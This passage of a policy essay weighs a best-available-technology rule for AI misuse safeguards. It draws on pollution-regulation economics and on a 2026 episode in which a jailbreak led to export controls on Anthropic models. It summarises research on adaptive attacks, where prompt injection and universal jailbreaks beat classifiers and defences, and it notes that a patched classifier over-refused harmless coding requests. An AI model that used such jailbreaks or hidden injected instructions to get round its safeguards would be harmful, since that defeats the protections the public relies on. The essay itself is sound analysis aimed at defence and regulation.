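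### How long should followers get?

A developer that already runs classifiers can update them quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the technique that prompted the US export controls in more than 99 percent of cases. That was less than three weeks after the government acted. But Anthropic was adding one narrow fix to a system it had been developing for well over a year. A company starting from nothing would have to write its policies, generate or buy data, train classifiers, connect them to its servers and have people attack the result. A better guide to that company's timeline is FAR.AI's estimate that the strongest defences took more than a year of testing and repair.

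A regulator might therefore give developers that already have the main components six months to comply, and the others a year. Each company should have a single deadline, after which every model it has on sale must meet the limit, whenever the model was released. Developers replace their models so quickly that a company given a separate deadline for each one might never have to comply.

Each new model would also need its own test, because a developer has to train a new probe whenever the activations change. In Reflection AI's replayed attacks, the average success rate fell below 1 percent, but 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one attack that worked and escaped the probe. A developer could therefore report a nearly perfect average even though a persistent attacker could still succeed on almost a fifth of the tasks. The replayed attacks also had no chance to adapt to the probe,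 so an inspector would need to attack the finished product with new methods to avoid overestimating its protection.

### Training methods and the line between old and new models

If a leader demonstrates a better way to filter dangerous material out of training data after C has trained its model, C can't use it without retraining, which may cost far more than the model will ever earn.

The evidence for filtering has become stronger. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The attackers retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more useful knowledge for the same reduction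 in dangerous knowledge. Token filtering also costs little and works even when some of the labels marking dangerous text are wrong.

Filtering became more effective as the models in these experiments grew, which is a good sign for a rule aimed at the largest developers. But the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Reflection AI's Beam has about 500 billion. Filtering also removes text about a subject, including much that a biologist may need. A user can still paste a dangerous paper into the conversation, or the model may find one online, so filtering can't replace classifiers for a model with internet access.

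More recent research aims to make this less blunt. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which studies a way to confine dual-use knowledge to separate modules inside a model. The developer can then switch the modules on for some users and off for others. If this works in large commercial models, a vetted virologist could have access to knowledge that an anonymous customer using the same model would not. So far it is a research result. A regulator might already be able to rely on it under the water law's broad idea of what is available, but would have to wait under a rule based on what developers have achieved in their products.

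For training methods, the fairest rule would bind only new models, much as the Clean Air Act sets a separate floor for new sources. "New" is difficult to define because developers often release several products from one expensive initial training run, adding further training each time. If the duty applied to every new product name, C might have to throw away a base model it had finished a month earlier. But if C could choose which models counted as new, it could keep selling products built on a model trained on unfiltered data for years. The sensible dividing line is the start of the initial training run. A developer that began a run after the deadline would have to filter its data, and products built on older runs would have to reach the required level by other means, such as stricter classifiers.

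Tougher pollution limits on new power plants encouraged utilities to keep old ones running. Special treatment for older base models could have a similar effect, though it should be smaller because customers abandon old models quickly. A developer might still keep using an old base model for an extra year to avoid the cost of filtering. An expiry date would limit this, for example by ending the special treatment two years after the new duty began.

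### Who should be excused?

The EU Code of Practice allows for simplified compliance, such as exemption from some reporting duties, for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps". Small firms can also ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. These allowances don't lower the standard for misuse safeguards in Measure 5.1.

A BAT rule should do roughly the same. A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is, and an attacker would use a small company's unprotected model. But small firms are at a disadvantage because much of the cost of a classifier is fixed. If building and maintaining one costs $3 million a year, a developer that earns $3 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, and one that earns $30 million would spend 10 percent. A regulator could give the smaller company more time to comply, free testing, and access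 to a shared library of attacks and training examples. If that wasn't enough, the company could offer the risky capabilities only to customers it had vetted, which requires less machine learning.

The case for exempting less capable models is much stronger. A model that can't give useful help with a biological weapon doesn't need safeguards that withstand 12 hours of attempts to get that help. The exemption should depend on what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, measured separately for each field, since a model may be weak in biology and strong in hacking. The Code already does something similar by exempting a developer from some outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has been through the full process.

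An exemption for "less capable" models has to use a fixed danger threshold rather than a comparison with the leading models. The best models improve so quickly that a model well behind them may still be more dangerous than anything on sale two years earlier. If the exemption covered, for example, every developer whose model scored below half the leader's score, each new frontier model would exempt more developers. The regulator would also have to retest exempt models after major updates, since better tools or further training can make a model more useful to an attacker.

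Open-weight models are the hardest case, because users who run their own copy can remove any classifier, even a probe. The developer, or a cloud company that sells access to the model, can still run classifiers on its own servers. Goodfire's work on Kimi K3 suggests that monitoring a model built by someone else is practical. A BAT rule could therefore apply the ordinary limit to any company that hosts an open-weight model for the public, though it wouldn't reach a criminal group that runs a copy on its own machines.

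For downloadable copies, the regulator would need a different measure, such as the effort needed to make the model useful for a weapon after an attacker has removed every removable safeguard. Filtering is the most promising way to do well on that measure, and the company that does best might not be the one with the best classifiers. But *Deep Ignorance* cautions that the risk from open-weight models depends partly on the resources and aims of people outside the developer's control. An attacker with more data and computing power than the experimenters used might still restore what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a paper in FAR.AI's catalogue *All Publications*, lists 16 unsolved technical challenges.

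Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the regulator would have to test open-weight models before release, and a later rise in the reference level could bind only the developer's next model. The time for testing may be short. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns a model that Moonshot AI released on July 16 and planned to publish openly by July 27. Eleven days may be enough to measure what a model can do, but not to filter its data and train it again. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards and no training method makes it safe enough, an exemption would leave the danger in place, and the regulator could not enforce the ordinary limit. It would have to forbid the open release and let the developer sell access through its own servers, but that is a decision about the model itself, which a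 best-available-technology rule cannot settle.

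## Would the rule punish the developer with the best defences?

A BAT rule would punish the leading developer if its rivals had to match its defences soon and could do so cheaply. If matching them cost rivals much more than it had cost the leader, the same rule could give the leader a further reason to improve. Economists have worked out both effects, mostly for factories and polluters, but nobody seems to have measured them for AI safeguards. The regulator has some control over the result, mainly through the lead time and what rivals pay for the methods they copy.

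### Why the leader might hold back

In centrally planned economies, a factory that beat this year's quota could expect a higher one next year, so a careful manager produced less than the factory could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) described basing future targets partly on current performance as "an almost universal feature of economic planning".

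The planner could promise not to raise the target, but managers may not believe the promise. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; final version 1985) examines that case. In its model, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only its managers know which. The planner offers a bonus scheme, observes the output, revises its guess about the factory and offers a second scheme. The managers of a productive factory can make it look unproductive at first to get easier terms later. To get them to reveal that it is productive, the planner should generally expect to pay a higher bonus per unit in the first period than it would if there were only one period.

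A BAT regulator has much the same problem. It can't credibly promise to ignore a better safeguard, because the rule exists so that the regulator will act when it learns of one.

Suppose developer A can build a better classifier for $12 million. Without a BAT rule, customers such as banks and hospitals would prefer A's product for two years, which is worth $10 million a year to A, so A comes out $8 million ahead. If the rule makes competitors B and C match A after one year, A earns only $10 million and loses $2 million overall. A therefore doesn't build the classifier, and B and C have no better classifier to match.

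This assumes that all of A's benefit comes from being better than B and C. Some of it may come from having fewer lawsuits and emergencies, which a safer model brings whatever rivals do. If 4 of the 10 came from these, A would earn 10 in the first year and 4 in the second, and finish 2 ahead.

A is also better placed than the Soviet factory, because it already meets the level its own result set. It mostly loses the freedom to loosen its safeguards later. For example, if a regulator had made Fable 5's July 2026 biology setting a binding limit, Anthropic might not have been able to loosen it in August. A's next model may also be harder to protect to the same level.

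A could hold back without cancelling the research. It could build the classifier and leave it switched off, submit its product for testing at a permissive setting, or stop publishing papers. Not publishing would be the easiest of these and probably the most common. It would also do a lot of damage, because rivals have learned much of what they know about classifiers from published work. Leaving a working safeguard off is riskier for A, which would struggle to justify that decision after a disaster.

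In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran an experiment where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects, which almost vanished once they introduced competition in the labour market. This is only mildly reassuring for AI safeguards, because a developer competes for customers but can't move to a more lenient regulator without giving up the market. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret, since Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that the usual statistical tests can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

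### Why the leader might gain

A stricter rule also raises costs for A's competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company can profit from this even if no competitor goes out of business, because rivals with higher costs produce less and charge more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

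Their condition for profit is that the market price must rise by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. If the firm keeps its output constant, the price rise is:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d / ((1 − s) × r)]

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and r measures how strongly rivals expand when it rises. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose A has half the market, d is 1 and r is 2. The bracket then equals 2, so a rule that adds 4 cents to the cost of each conversation B and C handle raises the price by 2 cents. A profits from the rule if its own cost per conversation rises by less than 2 cents.

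Cheap safeguards are the easiest to require of everyone, but the leader gains the least from the running costs they add for its rivals. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added almost 24 percent to running costs. For a model that costs 10 cents per conversation, that is about 2.4 cents, and by the same calculation the price would rise by about 1.2 cents. The 2026 version added about 1 percent, so the price would rise by a twentieth of a cent. With safeguards this cheap, the leader would have to gain in other ways, such as rivals spending a year of engineers' time on classifiers, postponing a release, or annoying their customers with clumsy refusals.

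Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, combines the two effects in one model. A regulator announces a standard, and firms decide how much to spend on finding cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator then revises the standard based on what the firms have achieved, and the firms compete for customers. A firm gains from innovating because its own compliance gets cheaper and a stricter standard burdens its rivals. But it must also meet the stricter standard itself and pay for the research, and some of its know-how may leak to rivals.

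Puller solved the model with invented numbers. A monopolist that expected the regulator to revise the standard did no research, because it had no rivals to burden. If the regulator could commit to keeping the original standard, the monopolist did research, and society got 98 percent of the possible benefit instead of 83 percent. With two competing firms, society got 99 percent even without that commitment, because a firm that held back on research risked that its rival would move ahead and raise its costs.

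The result depends on the innovator keeping its know-how. Puller also varied the share of each firm's advance that its competitor received for nothing:

| Share of an advance that leaks to the competitor | Research output of each firm | Pollution cut the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 97% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 96% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 93% |
| 80% | 0 | 90% |

A BAT regulator wants A's method to be easy to copy, because otherwise the method fails the feasibility test. But the easier the method is to copy, the less A gains from inventing it.

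The leader's incentive to innovate also depends on how far apart the two firms' compliance costs are. When the second firm's costs were only moderately higher, the leader had almost no reason to innovate more, because the regulator eased the standard to keep the market competitive. When they were much higher, the leader innovated heavily to push its competitor out, and the regulator let it happen because the pollution cuts were worth more than the lost competition. When the gap was wider still, the regulator gave up on the standard. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the equations he chose. The first result still seems plausible for AI, since a regulator that worries about small developers will be tempted to spare them, and the leader will know it.

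Companies have behaved as the model predicts. Whirlpool spent heavily on efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and supported the treaty that phased those chemicals out, while smaller producers had no substitutes ready.

In Puller's third case, the oil company Unocal gave California regulators research in 1991 showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulators adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, Unocal amended its application to resemble the standard, and the courts later let it collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. An AI developer could try the same thing, so a regulator should find out who owns a method before it bases a reference level on it.

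### What tips the balance

If the burden on B and C is worth 5 to A, the earlier loss of 2 becomes a gain of 3. More generally:

A's gain = (yearly advantage × years before rivals must match) + benefit from rivals' costs − cost of the improvement

| Time before rivals must match | No benefit from rivals' costs | Benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −7 | −2 |
| 1 year | −2 | 3 |
| 18 months | 3 | 8 |

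A breaks even at a little over 14 months if it gets no benefit from rivals' costs, and at about eight and a half months with the benefit of 5.

The yearly advantage is probably the least certain of these numbers. Some customers pay for safety, especially those who are regulated themselves. Many others are more likely to notice a model refusing to help with chemistry homework than resisting attempts to extract information about nerve agents. If the commercial advantage is close to zero, A loses little when competitors match it, but it also has little commercial reason to build the classifier. Its main motives would then be conscience or fear of a disaster, and the rule wouldn't weaken either much.

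Few developers would lead in everything. A might lead in biology and trail in cyber. If the regulator set a separate level for each kind of misuse, A would lose some of its lead in biology but gain from B's work in cyber, although it would have to pay to catch up. Anthropic has promised to raise its protections when a competitor's are better, so it can't regard matching them as wholly unreasonable.

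### When firms hold back together

Competition keeps Puller's two firms honest because each fears the other will move first. They can remove that fear by agreeing that neither will. Carmakers have twice been accused of making such an agreement over pollution controls.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay smog controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the allegations, one of which concerned a simple device that dealt with "blow-by", the fumes that leak past an engine's pistons. The device cost the buyer $5 to $10. GM had developed it and, starting with the 1963 models, let everyone use it free. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

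It also alleged that executives had lied when they called it technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The carmakers did so after companies outside the industry developed similar devices. Those companies mattered because a 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars only once a state board had certified at least two workable devices. Carmakers could delay the requirement by not submitting devices, but in 1964 the board certified devices from independent suppliers. A BAT rule for AI would have the same weakness if it required a level of safeguards only after two developers had reached it. Counting results from specialist firms that sell safeguards, as California counted outside suppliers, would make it harder for developers to stall.

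Another agreement among the carmakers weakened the incentive to be first. Since 1955 they had shared their pollution-control patents for free, so a company that invented something paid for the research and gained little in return. The government also accused them of using the agreement to hold down what they paid outside inventors.

The case never went to trial. The two sides negotiated for eight months and published a settlement on September 11, 1969, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies paid no fine under this consent decree, and no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the decree's main terms barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls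 and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

The European case is better documented because the companies admitted their part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills between June 2009 and October 2014. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. In effect, they agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do it.

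European competition law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated this one as a restriction "by object", meaning it was harmful enough by nature that nobody had to prove its effects. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that the companies therefore couldn't defend themselves by arguing that they had never carried it out. Because this was the first cartel decision based solely on technical development, the Commission cut the fines by 20 percent. Volkswagen still had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

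The Commission did not find that the cars broke emission limits. It also dropped a second charge, about filters for petrol cars, because the evidence was too weak. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* stresses that most of the charges were dropped and calls the case "uncharted territory".

Neither case proves that a ratchet causes collusion. The German companies faced a fixed European limit, and smaller tanks saved them money and space whether or not the limit later rose. But a ratchet would give companies another reason to collude, and only a handful of AI developers would have to agree. The leading ones already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, and those that signed the September 2026 White House accord have promised to meet regularly to discuss best practices.

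The Commission's competition department told the carmakers which joint work it considered harmless. It had no objection to a common filler neck for AdBlue, shared quality standards for the fluid, or minimum requirements for parts, which each company remained free to exceed. It also accepted a common position on future legislation, provided that the companies didn't use the talks to coordinate what they sold. The American decree was stricter on that point. By the same reasoning, developers could probably share new jailbreaks, test methods and formats for reporting incidents. They would risk breaking competition law if they agreed how strict their classifiers should be, or that nobody would release a better one before a certain date.

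### Did the June 2026 order punish a leader?

The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks at first like a real example of a developer being punished for leading on safeguards. Anthropic had advertised Fable's defences, somebody found a way round them, and the company lost its two newest products for nearly three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic switches both off |
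| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Both models return |

The government never published the order or its reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account. According to press reports, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The order relied on powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies and to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

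The law firm Mayer Brown doubted that the powers extended that far. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote use. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The company didn't object to the government having power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

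The June 26 exemption let Mythos 5 go to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but it left Fable 5 switched off. Fable came back with a new classifier that addressed only the reported technique. Nothing in the public record suggests that the government made a general level of safeguard performance a condition, for Anthropic or anyone else.

The government apparently did not hold rivals to the same test. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a consistent regulator would have restricted both models or neither. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to allow certain military uses and was already fighting the Pentagon over it. On June 26 another developer limited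 a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, but that restriction was agreed before release, and nobody reported that a jailbreak had prompted it.

A more innocent explanation is that officials may have believed Anthropic's own warnings. The same jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model, and Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought the company had in effect written the government's legal case in its own press releases.

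The episode is poor evidence about a BAT rule because the government acted on a flaw found in one product, without publicly comparing that product with others. Under a BAT rule, the regulator would first have asked whether anyone else's safeguards stopped the technique. If nobody's did, Anthropic would have been no worse than the best available, and the regulator would have needed some other power to take the model off sale. If a competitor's did, Anthropic would have had a lead time to match them. The officials behind the order were also in a wider dispute with the company, so we can't infer from it how an ordinary regulator would treat a leading developer.

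The events of June 2026 do offer a warning about disclosure. A developer that describes its model's dangers and defences in detail gives officials and competitors material to use against it, while one that says little may escape attention. A BAT rule would need a lot of detail from the developer with the best defences, which would have reason to hesitate after June 2026.

### Ways to protect the leader

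**Longer lead times.** In the invented example, A needs about 14 months before B and C match it. A lead time of six months to a year would give the rivals enough time for the engineering but would be too short for A. However, A's head start begins when it releases the safeguard, while the lead time begins only when the regulator sets the new level. If outside testing and rulemaking took six months and the lead time were a year, A would have 18 months and finish 3 ahead. American air law protects leaders in a comparable way by excluding from the average some plants that have only recently reached a very strict emission rate.

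Every extra month of lead time also leaves the public with weaker safeguards on B's and C's models. The delay is not worth the added risk if those models could help someone start an epidemic. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the regulator should keep the lead time short and compensate A in some other way.

**Paid licensing** is the most direct answer to the leakage problem in Puller's model. Suppose B and C would each spend 6 to develop a matching safeguard, or 3 if they could use A's training data and written policies. Each should then be willing to pay A up to 3 for access. If A charged each of them 2, they would still save 1 each, and A would collect 4, turning its loss of 2 into a gain of 2. The method would also spread faster.

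Setting the licence fee would be difficult. If the rule leaves B no practical alternative to A's method, A can charge almost anything, as refiners discovered with Unocal. A developer should therefore have to declare its patents and agree to a maximum fee before the regulator relies on its results. A performance limit would also help, because B could meet it with a different method. Licensing would be less useful where A's advantage comes from its staff's experience or from a probe that works only on its own model. A might also refuse to share material that could help attackers if it leaked from B.

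**Targets based on others' results** Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a way to make regulated monopolies cut their costs. The regulator sets each firm's price according to the costs of similar firms. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the savings, because its own price doesn't fall. Shleifer compared the scheme to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

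A regulator could set each developer's limit at the best result among the others. If A lets through 2 percent of attacks, B 10 percent and C 40 percent, A's limit would be 10 percent, and B's and C's would be 2 percent. If A improved to 1 percent, its own limit would stay at 10 percent, so it wouldn't lock itself into a level that its next model might miss. This removes the form of the ratchet effect that the Soviet factory faced. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* extends the idea and shows that, when firms' private information is correlated, comparing them can make up for a regulator's inability to commit itself. That condition probably holds in part for AI, because an attack that is hard for one developer to stop tends to be hard for others.

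But B and C would still have to match A after a year, so A would still lose 2 in the invented example. Firms in Shleifer's scheme earn more when they do better, whereas A would only get a looser limit. A could use that limit to weaken its safeguards from 2 percent to 10 percent. The regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum level for everyone, or could make this scheme more like Shleifer's by charging developers that fall behind and paying the money to those ahead. Tradable permits gave power companies a similar reward for buying scrubbers that did better than the old rules required.

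Yardstick schemes also give firms a reason to collude, because if they all perform poorly, they all get an easier target. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that interact repeatedly and found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. Daimler's immunity was roughly this kind of reward.

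A developer that finds a flaw in its own safeguards should be able to report it without inviting a recall. A statute could bar fines for a flaw that the developer reported promptly, shared with any competitor likely to have it too, and fixed by an agreed date. This protection should not cover a company that first hid the flaw or later ignored it. The statute couldn't rule out emergency action, but it could require officials to check whether comparable models have the same flaw and to explain any decision to restrict only one of them.

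Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features are of concern, it could publish them as a formal export-control category that applies to every developer. That would help with equal treatment. Companies would also need to know that sharing safeguards won't bring a competition case. A guidance letter like the one the carmakers received would give them that assurance, preferably before they meet rather than after they are fined.

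**Public recognition.** In Recital (f) of the EU Code of Practice, signatories agree that innovations achieving equal or better safety more efficiently should be recognised as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers fit this description closely. But the recital offers the innovator only credit, with no payment or head start, while suggesting that its method spread to competitors. For a company worried about the ratchet effect, that spread is the problem.

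Recognition would be worth more if buyers acted on it. A government could favour developers that had recently raised the reference level when awarding its own contracts, while the others caught up. In the invented example, contracts worth 3 to A would turn its loss into a small gain. This would also be much better for the public than a longer lead time, because B and C would still have to improve by the original date.

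## What happens to the rule when attackers break the best safeguard?

When attackers break the safeguard that set the standard, the regulator should keep the old limit for known attacks and give developers a short deadline to fix the new weakness. It should loosen the limit only if they can't. Pollution regulators rarely face this problem. A scrubber that removes 95 percent of a plant's sulphur dioxide this year will remove about as much next year if the operator maintains it. But attackers learn to get past AI safeguards, so Developer A's might let through 2 percent of attacks in March and 30 percent in April without A changing anything.

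### How far can a demonstrated level fall?

Measured protection falls most when researchers take a defence that did well against a fixed list of attacks and let an attacker adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes retests of two published defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. As few as 1 percent of attacks succeeded on the fixed test, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across twelve published defences. It also cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested.

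*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, all trying to make a model leak secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leaked everything. The only defence that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, was a filter in separate code that checked each answer before the user saw it. This is mildly encouraging for output classifiers, though a known secret is probably easier for a filter to detect than dangerous biology.

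Many of these defences were research prototypes or a few extra instructions in a prompt, and much of the work concerned hijacked agents, not malicious users. A commercial product with several layers should do better, but in February 2026 UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that one automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and fully succeeded once.

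Few criminals could have done the same. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also attacked OpenAI's classifier from accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer would probably have been banned. Both companies have since added mitigations against this method.

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks in July 2026 have been vulnerable to adaptive ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "our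 most robust yet". The institute found attacks on GPT-5.6 too, though Penligent, a security company, cautions that the public evidence doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could now repeat them.

A rule tied to scores on a fixed test could tighten for years without making models much harder to misuse. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that a detector which scores 10 percent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The regulator should therefore set the reference level using tests in which experts can adapt their attacks. It should also repeat those tests between reviews, because the time experts need to break the best systems has risen but could fall again. CNAS thinks the advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders more than once, and wants American officials to meet developers every month to track it.

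### What should happen to the limit?

Suppose the rule allows safeguards to let through at most 4 percent of test attacks, and all three invented developers meet that limit. A lets through 2 percent, B 3 percent and C 4 percent. Someone then publishes a new attack, and the regulator adds many variants of it to the test. A and B use similar classifiers, which now let through 30 and 35 percent of attacks. C's classifier works differently and lets through only 6 percent.

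If the regulator keeps the 4 percent limit and enforces it at once, all three developers have to leave the market over an attack that nobody knew about when they passed. If it keeps the limit without enforcing it, the developers learn that they can ignore it.

Loosening the limit to 30 percent, A's new rate, is worse. C could then weaken safeguards that still work, and all three developers could stop blocking attacks they had been blocking for a year. The regulator can avoid this by testing the old and new attacks separately. The 4 percent limit would still apply to the old attacks, which all three still stop, and the new attack would get its own deadline.

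The regulator could also suspend the model, as the US government in effect did with Fable 5. According to Lawfare's summary of an account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic had already argued that other public models gave similar help. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the software vulnerabilities Fable had found. If so, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model throughout. Suspension makes more sense when a jailbreak gives people dangerous help they can't get elsewhere and can't be fixed quickly.

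A duty to repair the safeguard within a set time is the best default, provided that somebody checks the repair. The US testing body, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards before Fable 5 returned. The UK institute had earlier spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version.

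A hurried repair can also make a product worse for honest users. Fable 5's new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. Making a classifier more sensitive is often the quickest repair, so the regulator might let a developer exceed the cap on false refusals for a few weeks before enforcing it again.

Patching a safeguard is not enough to stop some attacks. UK AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop its automated attack method, because the method can generate new jailbreaks. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A developer that judges each conversation separately might therefore have to add a different kind of safeguard, which would take longer than retraining its existing one.

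The deadline for responding to a jailbreak should depend on how dangerous it is. CNAS would have officials assess how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could reproduce it. The response could range from a patch, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to shutting off public access. A regulator might allow two days for a widely shared jailbreak that gives useful help with a pathogen, and sixty days for one that exposes minor software flaws.

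If the deadline passes and nobody has fully repaired the damage, the regulator has evidence that the old level is no longer achievable. Suppose A is back down to 8 percent on the enlarged test, B is down to 12, and C has stayed at 6. The strictest level that two unrelated developers have reached is 8 percent, which could become the new limit. The new limit should expire after perhaps six months, so that developers gain little by repairing slowly in the hope of an easier target.

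### What would a no-loosening rule do?

The Clean Water Act's anti-backsliding rule restricts such adjustments, but it has six exceptions, which EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) sets out. Congress enacted the rule in 1987, according to Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, an EPA memo. If A's 4 percent limit were in a water permit and A asked to loosen it, three of the exceptions might help.

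| Exception in the water rule | Would a new attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| New information that would have justified a looser limit at the start | Perhaps, but revised test methods don't count, and the attack reaches A through a revised test |
| An event beyond the plant's control, with no reasonably available remedy | Yes, until someone finds a repair |
| The plant installed the right equipment and ran it properly, but still missed the limit | Yes, if A kept its classifiers up to date |

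The exception for properly run equipment fits best. It would let A's limit rise only to the level A achieves, and A would first have to show that it had maintained its safeguards. Maintaining a classifier would have to mean retraining it against newly discovered attacks, much as maintaining a scrubber means replacing worn parts. A developer that had ignored a known jailbreak for months therefore couldn't use the exception.

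The water rule also has a safety clause, which applies even when a plant qualifies for an exception. In the manual's example, a plant has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100 and asks for a limit of 100. New modelling shows that the river would meet its quality standard if the limit were 75. The plant can have 75 but not 100, however well it has run its equipment. An AI rule could likewise combine a general ban on loosening limits, an exception for careful developers and a level that no exception can cross. It should also set an expiry date for each exception, because A may find a repair a month after getting one.

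A no-loosening rule also has to specify what must not loosen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a voluntary version of such a rule for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" and says its measures will not get weaker. It adds that it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

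Such a promise prevents Anthropic from removing its classifiers, but it compares any replacement to the old system instead of requiring a specific result. If attackers learn to break the original classifiers in an afternoon, a replacement that also lasts an afternoon is just as robust and would satisfy the promise. A legal rule would do better to set a required result, such as the number of hours a safeguard must withstand expert teams, and to retest safeguards with current attacks.

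### If everyone copies the leader, can one attack beat them all?

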